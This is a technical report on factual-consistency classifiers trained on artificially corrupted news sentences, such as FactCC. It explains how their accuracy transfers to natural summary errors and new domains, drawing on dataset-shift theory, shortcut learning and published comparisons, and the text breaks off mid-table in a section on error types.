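# Factual-consistency classifiers trained on artificial errors: how well they transfer to new domains and later text

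## What these classifiers do and how artificial errors train them

A factual-consistency classifier is a model trained to label a claim consistent if the source document it was written from supports everything in it, and inconsistent otherwise. The claim is usually a sentence from a summary, but can be a whole summary or the answer to a question. Developers run these classifiers on the output of generators, the models that write the text, because generators readily produce fluent sentences with no basis in the document. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from 2018 and 2019 that found such errors in up to 30% of machine-written summaries. Newer generators still make them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found unsupported content in 35%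 of the answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents, though the team had picked questions on which errors seemed likely.

A classifier needs many labeled pairs of documents and claims to learn from. Many classifiers were trained on pairs made by synthetic corruption, in which a program edits a correct sentence to make it wrong, so nobody has to label it by hand. The sentences came mostly from news articles. In use, a classifier has to detect natural errors, which a text generator or a person makes without being asked to, in every domain, meaning every kind of text with its own subject, vocabulary and style. Its labels are useful there only if training on artificial errors has prepared it to detect natural ones.

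### Consistency with a source and truth in the world

A claim is factually consistent with a document if the document supports it, whether or not the claim is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it does not give the year of the election. The BBC's own one-sentence summary and a language model's summary both correctly put the election in 2016. A factual-consistency classifier should still label both summaries inconsistent, because nothing in the article supports that year. Conversely, if a newspaper misreports a death toll, a summary that repeats the wrong figure is consistent with the article, although fact checking, which tests a claim against everything known, would reject it.

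Maynez and colleagues also introduced a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, which most later work has kept. An intrinsic error misuses or recombines information found in the document. One system summarised the Goldsmith article with the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan"; the article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not identify him as mayor. An extrinsic error adds information absent from the document. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, using a first name that does not appear in the article. "2016" is also an extrinsic error, so an extrinsic error can be true, but over 90% of those in the study were false.

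Maynez and colleagues count a claim as supported if a reader can infer it from the document, but people differ on how much inference and background knowledge to allow. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, say that factuality is ill-defined and depends on each dataset's annotators. They add that the generators of the time seldom produced the difficult cases.

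The closest older task is natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one text entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Large hand-made training sets do exist for this task. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released one, SNLI, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), it holds 570,000 English sentence pairs, which crowd workers created by reading an image caption and writing sentences that it entailed, contradicted or left open. A successor, MNLI, works the same way but takes its starting sentences from nine sources. An NLI model can easily serve as a consistency classifier if "entails" counts as consistent and the other two answers as inconsistent. ("2016" would fall under "leaves open", since the Goldsmith article does not contradict it.) But the NLI pairs are single sentences, while the support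 for a claim may be spread across a whole article. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried ready-made NLI models on errors in summaries and found that they did not perform well enough.

### Why labels are scarce

Hand-labelling document-claim pairs is slow. In one experiment by Kryściński and colleagues, crowd workers spent an average of 225 seconds on each pair. At that rate, labelling a million pairs once would take more than 60,000 hours.

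The resulting labels are also unreliable. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics such as kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. The three crowd workers per pair in that experiment reached a kappa of 0.16. Kryściński and colleagues tried to crowdsource a larger set of labels but gave up because agreement was low, and they labelled 931 validation examples and 503 test examples themselves. They cite Falke and colleagues, who needed twelve annotations per example to reach a kappa of 0.75.

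Annotators agree less on some kinds of error than on others. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, of 0.56 for whether a summary contains an extrinsic error and only 0.19 for an intrinsic one. A plausible reason is that annotators can check for an invented name by searching the article, but must reread it carefully to notice that a correct name is paired with the wrong job.

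Training the annotators helps. After two pilot rounds, Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached kappas between 0.67 and 0.73 when marking individual words. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports 0.81 for two annotators on 300 answers to questions, but their task was different, since they judged whether an answer was true and could consult outside evidence. Consistency with long documents remains hard to judge. Chen and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training, after which each was right about 77% of the time alone, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The team eventually collected as many as six votes on a sentence. More votes do not settle every disagreement. *VeriTrail* (2025) reviewed the claims that had divided its annotators and found that some disagreements were mistakes and others were reasonable differences in how people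 read the claim or the evidence.

### The FactCC procedure

Kryściński and colleagues avoided the problem by using a program to generate the errors. The training data for their classifier, FactCC, can be built from articles alone.

The program picks a random sentence from each article and adds it unchanged to the training examples, labeled "consistent" because the article contains it word for word. A machine-translation service then translates the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. This changes the wording slightly but should preserve the meaning, so the program labels the paraphrase "consistent" too.

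Next the program spoils both versions, with four kinds of edit:

- For an entity swap, a name recogniser lists the people, places and institutions in the sentence and in the article, and the program replaces one name in the sentence with another from the article.
- A number swap does the same with dates and figures.
- A pronoun swap replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical type, so that a possessive stays a possessive.
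- Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "has" or "was", or removes it if it is already there.

The program labels every claim these edits produce "inconsistent". Finally, it adds noise by doubling or dropping each word with a fixed probability. The noise imitates the stutters of text generators at the time and does not change the label.

Suppose a local paper prints two sentences: "Anna Weber has hired 40 people for her bakery in Whitby. Paul Marsh, who owns a rival shop in Leeds, employs 15." If the program picks the first sentence, it can produce the following.

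| Edit | Resulting claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anna Weber has hired 40 people for her bakery in Whitby. | consistent |
| Translation and back | Anna Weber has recruited 40 people for her Whitby bakery. | consistent |
| Entity swap | Paul Marsh has hired 40 people for her bakery in Whitby. | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Anna Weber has hired 15 people for her bakery in Whitby. | inconsistent |
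| Pronoun swap | Anna Weber has hired 40 people for his bakery in Whitby. | inconsistent |
| Negation | Anna Weber has not hired 40 people for her bakery in Whitby. | inconsistent |
| Number swap on the paraphrase | Anna Weber has recruited 15 people for her Whitby bakery. | inconsistent |
| Noise on the original | Anna Weber has has hired 40 people for her bakery in Whitby. | consistent |

Applying each of the four edits to both versions of this sentence could produce eight inconsistent claims. Many sentences produce fewer because they have no number or pronoun to swap. Kryściński and colleagues obtained 1,003,355 examples from the whole collection of articles, 50.2% of them inconsistent.

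They chose the edits after reading the output of current summarisation systems and finding that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. Errors of negation and common sense were less frequent. Still, this way of creating errors leaves patterns in the data that matter for the rest of this report.

The wrong words come from the article itself. Paul Marsh and the number 15 both appear in the bakery article, so a classifier can't catch the swap just by looking for names or numbers that aren't in the article. This makes the errors harder to detect. The errors are also intrinsic, because no step in the procedure brings in a fact from outside the article. The training data therefore contains no deliberate errors like "Nigel" or "2016".

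The consistent examples are also narrow, because each one copies or lightly rewords a single source sentence. None condenses several paragraphs into a short, newly worded claim. A model could therefore do well in training by finding the article sentence that best matches the claim and checking whether a word is out of place. Kryściński and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that summarisation systems at the time mostly rephrased single sentences and short passages. They also listed the lack of paraphrases spanning several sentences as something to fix.

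Some of the planted errors can be spotted without reading the article. The program puts people, places and institutions into one group, so it can replace a person with a place. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". In Goyal and Durrett's example of a pronoun swap, "its" becomes "her" in a sentence about Apple's new tablet. A model can learn to reject claims like these just because they read oddly, which doesn't help it catch a wrong claim that reads well.

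The model was ordinary for its time. The team started with the base version of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model already trained on a large body of general text, and trained it further on the million examples. This took ten passes through the data and about 23 hours on eight graphics processors. The model takes the article and the claim as one sequence, and a single added layer uses BERT's representation of the pair to label the claim consistent or inconsistent. Because the program records where it made each edit, the team could also train a second version, FactCCX, to mark the suspect words in the claim and the relevant passage in the article. Crowd workers who saw those marks checked claims 21% faster and agreed with one another somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.25.

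### Two news datasets

FactCC's training sentences came from CNN/DailyMail, one of two collections of news articles and summaries used throughout this research. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, adapted it from a question-answering dataset. CNN and the Daily Mail publish short bullet points with their stories online, and the team joined each story's bullets, in order, to make its summary. The training portion has 286,817 articles, which average 766 words. The summaries average 53 words in three or four sentences.

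The other collection is XSum, short for "extreme summarization". Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built it from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, using the introductory sentence of each article as the summary of the rest.

The CNN/Daily Mail and XSum datasets differ most in how far the summaries stray from the wording of the article. Narayan and colleagues found that about 17% of the words in both CNN and Daily Mail summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 36% in XSum summaries. For pairs of adjacent words, the shares are about 54% and 83%. The summary of their sample article reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. In the article, the child is "a young girl" and the beach lies south-west of Lisbon. To accept the summary, a classifier has to connect Lisbon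 with Portugal and a girl with a child, and combine details from several sentences. FactCC's consistent examples give almost no practice in making such inferences.

XSum takes the introductory sentence of a BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. Journalists put facts in that sentence that they do not repeat below it, so the remaining article does not support them. Maynez and colleagues checked 500 of these BBC-written summaries, which generators trained on XSum learn from, and found unsupported content in 76.9%, nearly all of it extrinsic.

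### Two measures of a classifier

Plain accuracy is misleading when most claims are consistent. Goyal and Durrett report that 14% of summaries contain an error in the CNN/DailyMail validation set that Kryściński and colleagues labelled. If 86 of 100 claims are consistent and 14 are not, a program that always answers "consistent" is right 86% of the time but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent claims and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so this program scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier that accepts 80 of the 86 consistent claims and catches 7 of the 14 inconsistent ones has a plain accuracy of 87%, only one point higher, but a balanced accuracy of (93% + 50%) / 2, or about 72%. FactCC's balanced accuracy was 73% on summaries from CNN/DailyMail systems and 54% on those from XSum systems.

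Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a claim counts as consistent. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, but ROC-AUC doesn't. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly picked consistent claim scores higher than a randomly picked inconsistent one. Random guessing gives 50% on both measures. Suppose three consistent claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The consistent claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairings (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 83%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts two of the three consistent claims and rejects one of the two inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases balanced accuracy to 83%, because the classifier then rejects both inconsistent claims and still accepts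 two consistent ones.

The difference matters when a classifier is used on unfamiliar text. Halving every score in the example would leave the ranking unchanged, so ROC-AUC would still be 83%. But no claim would pass a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would label all five inconsistent and its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%. Poor balanced accuracy in an out-of-domain test, on a kind of text absent from training, may therefore come from a misplaced threshold, which a few labelled examples can correct. Changing the threshold can't fix a poor ROC-AUC, because the scores themselves no longer separate consistent claims from inconsistent ones.

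## What theory predicts when training and test errors differ

FactCC is trained on one collection of document-claim pairs and then used to judge another. In statistical learning theory, each collection is a sample from a probability distribution, and the question is how far a classifier's accuracy on one carries over to the other. Although the theory was not developed for summaries or news, it is useful here because it separates the ways in which artificial and natural errors can differ and shows which of these differences reduce accuracy.

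### What can change between training and use

Each example has a document d, a claim c and a label y. Write P(d, c, y) for the probability of meeting a particular combination. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between this distribution in training and in use. To see what such a difference can consist of, split the distribution into factors:

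P(d, c, y) = P(d) × P(y | d) × P(c | d, y)

A document turns up, a claim about it is consistent or inconsistent with some probability, and the wording of the claim depends on both. Inconsistent claims come in several types, such as a wrong name or an invented date. If e stands for the type, the last factor splits again for these claims:

P(c | d, inconsistent) = sum over all e of P(e | d, inconsistent) × P(c | d, e)

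The factors cover the documents, the share of errors, the style of correct claims, and the mix and form of the errors. The rule annotators use to label a given pair can also change.

| What can change | In FactCC's training data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Whatever users supply |
| Style of correct claims | One source sentence, copied or translated and back | Often a new sentence that condenses several |
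| Mix and form of errors | Swapped names, numbers and pronouns; added or removed "not" | Whatever the generator gets wrong, including invented facts |
| Share of errors | 50.2% | Depends on the generator |
| Labelling rule | An edited claim is inconsistent | A person reads the document and judges |

The developers choose the training documents. Kryściński and colleagues meant theirs to match the test documents, since their method calls for articles from the same domain as the summarisation systems to be checked. They could also have changed the share of errors by discarding some examples. But the program that generates the examples fixes the style of correct claims, the types of error and the labelling rule, so running it on ten times as many articles would not change them.

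The program's labelling rule differs slightly from an annotator's. If an article mentions that Whitby is in Yorkshire, and the program replaces "Whitby" with "Yorkshire" in a claim about a bakery there, the claim is still supported, but the program labels it inconsistent. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) read 200 claims that a language model in their own program had written to be wrong, and found that about 14% of the supposed intrinsic errors and 19% of the supposed extrinsic ones were not errors.

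If the rule stays the same, though, so that a given pair always gets the same label, the only thing that can change is which pairs turn up. Storkey (2009), in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, calls this covariate shift and argues that a correct model needs no adjustment for it. For example, a smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the lung cancer risk of a given smoking habit. By the same reasoning, a classifier that had learned to check whether a document supports a claim would work on invented facts as well as on swapped names, and on medical papers as well as on news. If a classifier fails on these new pairs, it must have learned something else that happened to work on its training pairs.

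A change in the share of errors does the least harm. If a classifier consistently catches 95% of wrong claims (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones (its false alarms), its balanced accuracy is 92.5% however common errors are. But its flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. When half of all claims are wrong, 90% of the flagged claims are wrong. When only 14% are wrong, as in the summaries that Kryściński and colleagues labelled for validation, this falls to 61%.

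A changed mix of errors does affect balanced accuracy. Storkey calls this source component shift, in which the data come from several sources whose proportions change. A classifier that catches 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of invented names has a recall of 78% if wrong numbers make up four fifths of the errors and invented names the rest, but 42% if those proportions are reversed. The change is larger for FactCC because the program that generates its training errors is not designed to produce extrinsic ones, so any recall it has on invented facts comes from generalising beyond the errors it was trained on.

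Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in the labelling rule "concept shift". For example, one team of annotators may accept "2016" in the summary of the Goldsmith article because any reader could supply the year, while another rejects it. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest kind of shift that anyone had tackled, and thought it impossible to solve when the inputs change too. A classifier trained on news and applied to biomedical text may well face both changes, since the documents, claims and annotators are all new.

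### A limit on the error on new data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. For a classifier h:

error of h on new data ≤ error of h on training data + D + λ

Training error here means the error on the whole distribution that the training examples came from. It can be estimated from a held-out sample. If both labels count equally, it is 100% minus balanced accuracy.

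D measures the distance between the two distributions. Take any two classifiers from the same family, say two versions of BERT with different weights. Count how often they disagree on training-type pairs, and how often on new pairs. D is the largest gap between those two rates that any two members of the family can produce. (It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. Their full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating it from samples.)

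λ, the Greek letter lambda, concerns the best joint classifier, the member of the family whose errors on the two distributions have the smallest sum. λ is that sum. A large λ means that nothing in the family does well on both kinds of data, in which case training on one is a poor way to prepare for the other.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Whenever h is wrong about a new pair, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of h on new data is at most the error of h* there plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most D higher than on training data. Whenever they disagree on a training pair, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. The error of h on new data is therefore at most its training error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* on training and new data.

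With a training error of 5%, a D of 3 points and a λ of 4%, the error on new data can't exceed 12%, and the classifier is safe to use. With the same training error and λ but a D of 50 points, the limit is 59%, which is worse than guessing. A limit that high doesn't prove that the classifier will fail, because D reflects the worst pair of classifiers in the family, and those may have nothing to do with the classifier that training produces. For example, if every new document started with a reference number and no training document did, two classifiers that disagree only on documents with such a number would push D up to 100 points, but a classifier that ignores the number would lose no accuracy because of it.

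For consistency checking, λ should be fairly small. A careful reader can recognise both a swapped name and an invented one, so a good enough classifier should be able to as well. But λ may not be small if the labelling rule changes. If two teams labelled the same pairs and disagreed on one in ten, any classifier would be wrong about each disputed pair by one team's labels, so λ would be at least 10%. Measuring λ requires labels from the new domain.

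Distance is easier to estimate because it needs no consistency labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest mixing examples from both sources and training a model to tell which source each came from. The fewer mistakes the model makes, the larger the distance. FactCC's claims are mostly copied news sentences and XSum's are freshly worded summaries, so a model could probably sort them almost without error. The bound on test error would then be close to or above 100%, which is useless as a forecast. The bound is still useful as a warning that low error on artificial examples does not by itself guarantee low error on other data.

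### Shortcuts

The bound applies to every classifier in the family, including many that do equally well in training, so it doesn't predict which of them training will pick. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the positions change.

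Nothing in the training pictures showed that the network was meant to classify by shape, and more pictures with the same layout would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcuts persist even when datasets grow by several orders of magnitude. The same concern applies to FactCC, whose million training examples all come from the same few edits.

An ordinary held-out test has the same blind spot, because the program that made the training examples also made the test examples. Goyal and Durrett trained three classifiers on FactCC-style errors in XSum. The classifiers scored between 94% and 96% on held-out errors of the same kind, but between 51% and 54% on real XSum summaries with human labels. Goyal and Durrett also tracked a classifier during training on CNN/DailyMail and found that its score on artificial errors rose steadily while its score on real ones fluctuated. A developer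 who watched only the artificial score therefore could not have told which version to keep.

A classifier trained on corrupted text can learn at least two shortcuts. One is to reject claims that read oddly, without consulting the document. Clumsy swaps give some errors away, and the word "not" probably does too, because most news sentences are affirmative and the program creates errors by adding "not" to them.

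A direct test for this shortcut is to hide the document and measure how well a model can still predict the label. Utama and colleagues ran it on three datasets of artificial errors. On FactCC's data, always choosing the more common label would be right 51% of the time. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, reached 82% from the claim alone. A much simpler model that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order reached only 60%. Most of the clues therefore seem to lie in how the words fit together, which is where a careless swap would show. Some may lie in facts RoBERTa picked up in pretraining, such as which club a coach works for, which would also let it detect errors without the document.

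The other two datasets also had this weakness. On Falsesum's data, RoBERTa reached 69% without seeing the document, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 78% on DocNLI, which Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built partly by altering words, names and whole sentences in news summaries.

Yin and colleagues had noticed this problem in the first version of their data, where a model that saw only the claims could predict many labels by telling real summaries from altered ones. They therefore added pairs in which the claim is an altered summary and the document is a slightly longer version of the same altered text, so the claim is supported. In other added pairs, the claim is a real summary and the document is an altered one, so the claim is unsupported. After these additions, the claim-only model scored 22 on their test data on the F1 measure, which combines recall with the share of positive answers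 that are right. Random guessing scored 20, and a model that also read the documents scored 61.

That is hard to reconcile with the 78% that Utama and colleagues found. The measures and the balance of labels differ, with only about 12% of Yin and colleagues' test pairs supported. Yin and colleagues also added the supported altered summaries only to the training data, so the altered summaries in the test data are still always wrong. A model trained on examples like those in the test data could learn the old cue again.

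There may be a trade-off between accurate labels and natural claims. Yin and colleagues read 200 altered summaries and found that none was still supported, which they attribute to the large number of changes in each. Falsesum's claims are harder to recognise as fakes, but more of them are mislabelled.

A high claim-only score proves that a shortcut exists in the data. It doesn't prove that FactCC, which always receives the article, takes it.

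The evidence is stronger for the other shortcut, which does use the document and consists of judging how closely the claim follows the article's wording. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found a correlation of 0.36 between FactCC's scores and human judgments of summaries from 16 systems trained on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC's scores had a higher correlation, 0.59, with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Density alone predicted the human judgments better than FactCC did.

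Durmus and colleagues define a spurious cue in a way that would include density if it correlates with the right answer in the usual test data but not in a carefully chosen test, and the classifier still follows it there. They looked for such a test among the better systems, which reword heavily but stay accurate, and all copy about equally little. FactCC picked the more accurate of two systems 79% of the time across all 16 systems, but only 38% of the time within the better group, below the 50% expected by chance. Density did almost the same, with 81% and 40%.

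Correlations like these could still have another cause, but Durmus and colleagues also changed the training. They trained Electra, another pretrained model, to judge consistency while penalising any internal representation from which density could be predicted. The resulting classifier picked the more accurate system 59% of the time within the better group, compared with 28% for a version of FactCC built on Electra without the penalty. This suggests that relying on copied wording caused many of the mistakes.

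The shortcut also makes a classifier accept too many wrong summaries. Utama and colleagues divided FactCC's human-labelled test summaries into five groups by how much each overlaps with its article. In a group with very high overlap, a model trained partly on FactCC's data labelled most wrong summaries consistent, and its balanced accuracy was close to 50%. A summary can use only phrases from the article and still attribute an action to the wrong person.

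Training on natural errors doesn't remove shortcuts by itself. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined newer detectors that read the generator's internal activity. It used RAGTruth, a dataset of language-model errors that people labelled in three tasks. Errors were far more common in one task, turning structured data into prose. One model made errors in 86% of its answers to that task, compared with about half for question answering and summarising. A rule that called every answer to that task wrong reached a ROC-AUC of 71%, while the best detector reached 75%. When that detector was applied to a different dataset without retuning, its ROC-AUC was 50%.

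### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these changes combine. Suppose a classifier trained on swaps has 95% recall on held-out swaps and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its balanced accuracy is (95% + 90%) / 2 = 92.5%.

On real summaries, the classifier would do worse. Suppose 60% of the errors are extrinsic and 40% intrinsic, the mix that Goyal and Durrett counted in XSum summaries by one system. The classifier catches only 20% of the extrinsic errors, because it rarely flags an invented fact that reads well. It catches 50% of the intrinsic ones, because real mix-ups are subtler than random swaps. Its overall recall is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. The false-alarm rate rises to 30% because correct summaries now reword the article freely. Balanced accuracy is (32% + 70%) / 2 = 51%.

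Because balanced accuracy is an average, the loss of 41.5 points splits cleanly among the changes.

| Change | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on extrinsic errors is 20%, not 95% | 0.6 × 75 / 2 | 22.5 |
| Recall on intrinsic errors is 50%, not 95% | 0.4 × 45 / 2 | 9 |
| False alarms are 30%, not 10% | 20 / 2 | 10 |
| Total | | 41.5 |

Over half of the loss comes from types of error that the training data lacked. Nearly a quarter comes from correct claims written in a style that the training data also lacked. A program that made more realistic errors but still copied its correct claims from the article would not reduce this second part of the loss.

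The error rises from 7.5% to 49%, so by Ben-David and colleagues' bound, D and λ together must total at least 41.5 percentage points. The bound doesn't show which of the three changes caused the increase. The table does, but only because the example gives separate rates for each kind of claim, which a single score on real summaries would not provide.

The classifier in this example would also not be very useful in practice. It flags 32% of wrong claims and 30% of correct ones. If 14% of all claims are wrong, then about 15% of the flagged ones are, so a flagged claim is barely more likely to be wrong than a claim picked at random. A different threshold might help, but one pair of rates isn't enough to determine whether it would.

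Suppose instead that the developers trained the classifier to catch 95% of extrinsic errors, the same rate as for swaps, and changed nothing else. Recall would rise to 77% and balanced accuracy to 73.5%. If they also got the false-alarm rate back down to 10%, balanced accuracy would reach 83.5%. How much a real classifier could gain this way depends on which errors generators actually make.

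## Artificial errors compared with the errors that models make

In 2020, Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on claims generated by summarisation systems. They used their own labels for CNN/DailyMail and those of Maynez and colleagues for XSum. For comparison, they trained the same BERT model on two large datasets of human-written claims, the NLI dataset MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

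| Training data | Balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail | Balanced accuracy on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's artificial errors | 72.65% | 54.11% |
| MNLI | 51.39% | 59.92% |
| FEVER | 52.07% | 55.23% |

FactCC beat the MNLI model by more than 20 points on CNN/DailyMail but trailed it by almost six on XSum. Kryściński and colleagues had expected a result like this. People wrote the MNLI and FEVER claims in their own words, so those claims are more like XSum summaries than FactCC's training examples, which are lightly edited article sentences.

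Still, 60% is a poor score, and the training data may explain part of it. Before training the comparison models on MNLI and FEVER, the team removed every example in which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Claims with an invented first name usually fall into this category. The comparison models therefore had no more deliberate training on extrinsic errors than FactCC did.

FactCC's lead over the MNLI model on CNN/DailyMail is too large to be chance. If errors were as common in the test set as in the validation set (14%), the test set would contain about 70 wrong claims, and the margin of error on FactCC's score would be roughly six points either way. But the lead shrank in another test using data from Falke and colleagues. Each item in that test pairs one article sentence with a right claim and a wrong one, and the model has to score the right one higher. FactCC failed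 on 30.0% of the pairs and the MNLI model on 32.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the MNLI model could rank claims nearly as well as FactCC when the evidence was a single sentence. Its 51% score on whole articles may reflect trouble with long documents or a badly chosen threshold more than an inability to recognise errors.

Kryściński and colleagues also read the examples their models got wrong. Most violated common sense in ways that people spot easily but that can't be reproduced with simple edits. The models also misjudged claims that drew on distant parts of an article. The edits did not adequately cover mistakes about time or what a pronoun refers to.

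### Counting the errors by hand

Goyal and Durrett compared artificial and natural errors directly in 2021. They sorted errors into four groups, illustrated with an article in which Apple's lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, discusses a mobile network run by Telstra. Entity errors concern names, quantities and dates, as when a summary calls the lawyer "Paul Telstra". Event errors concern who did what, as when a summary reports a press conference that the article never mentions. Noun-phrase errors attach a wrong or invented description to something other than a name. The fourth group is ungrammatical or otherwise garbled text. Each of the first three groups includes intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information in the article, as "Paul Telstra" does, and extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't there, such as the press conference.

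Goyal and Durrett then labelled 100 XSum summaries by BART, one of the best generators at the time, and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten systems. In the XSum summaries, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. They trace these errors to the flawed BBC-written summaries that BART was trained on. They attribute the other 40%, which were intrinsic, largely to BART incorrectly combining information from different parts of an article.

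Errors in the CNN/DailyMail summaries were mostly intrinsic and mostly about events. They typically arose when a system shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary described two Delaware boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there.

FactCC's edits also produce intrinsic errors, but of a different kind. Goyal and Durrett labelled a sample of artificial errors in the same way and found that almost all the intrinsic event errors came from pronoun swaps. Training on swaps such as "its" to "her" gives a classifier little practice in detecting that a summary wrongly places a hospital on an island.

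To find out how much this mismatch matters, they trained classifiers on two kinds of artificial data. The first used FactCC's edits. For the second, a paraphrasing model rewrote a correct summary many times, and a program kept the tenth-best version. They expected a low-ranked rewrite to be more likely to contain a mistake, and the mistake to resemble those that other generators make. The program labelled new information in the rewrite as wrong.

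They trained three classifiers on each kind. One judged the summary as a whole, as FactCC does. The other two judged each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object, and rejected the summary if they found even one link that the article didn't support. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three classifiers.

| Artificial training data | Held-out artificial errors | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
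|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |

The best score on real CNN/DailyMail summaries was 76.7%. The paraphrases, which were supposed to be more realistic, gave no clear advantage on XSum and did worse on CNN/DailyMail.

Unfamiliar articles can't explain the XSum result, because the training examples for that test also came from XSum. The artificial errors may have been of the wrong kind, as Goyal and Durrett conclude, but the "consistent" labels are also suspect. Both methods started from the BBC-written summaries and treated them as correct, although about three quarters of them contain unsupported content. A classifier trained this way learns to label as consistent the kinds of additions that human annotators mark as errors. The near-chance scores therefore don't show how well the same edits would work with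 correctly labeled "consistent" examples.

### Human labels and the test in the other direction

Goyal and Durrett next trained the classifiers on 2,000 of Maynez and colleagues' human-labelled XSum examples and tested them on 500 others. The best classifier scored 78.7%, about 25 points more than any of them had scored when trained on 40,000 or more artificial examples. It was one of the two that judge grammatical links, and it was trained using the exact words that annotators had marked as unsupported. The classifier that judged whole summaries scored only 65.6% after training on the same examples, so the detail of the labels mattered as well as their origin.

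On CNN/DailyMail, however, the best classifier trained on these human labels scored only 55.9%, about 21 points below the best one trained on artificial errors. Training on real errors marked by people is therefore not enough by itself to make a classifier transfer, even to another collection of news summaries.

Part of that drop could come from the threshold. Most XSum summaries contain an error and most CNN/DailyMail claims do not, so a classifier trained on XSum may reject far too many claims from other datasets. ROC-AUC would show how much of the drop comes from the threshold.

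Classifiers trained on the human labels did transfer from one generator to another within XSum. Goyal and Durrett left one generator's summaries out of the training data and tested the classifier on that generator. Across four generators it scored between 74% and 85%, about the same as when the training data included 200 of the generator's own summaries. The four generators had different designs, but all were trained on the same BBC summaries. A generator's training data may therefore affect the errors a classifier has to detect more than its design does.

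### Errors that the editing rules leave out

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) divided errors into seven types, a more detailed typology that shows where FactCC's edits fall short. They collected labels for 2,250 summaries, 1,250 from five CNN/DailyMail systems and 1,000 from four XSum systems. Three annotators checked every sentence.

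The examples use a short article. It reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before human trials. It also says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun. The last column of the table compares each error type with FactCC's edits.

| Type of error | Example | Closest FactCC edit |
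|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. | Negation; no edit replaces a verb |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | Entity swap, but only for people, places and institutions |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. | Number swap, or entity swap for a place |
| Coreference | "They" refers to the wrong people or to nobody. | Pronoun swap |
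| Discourse link | Scientists run the human trials, then sequence the DNA. | None |
| Out of article | China has begun trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. | None |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to understand. | None; added noise leaves the label unchanged |

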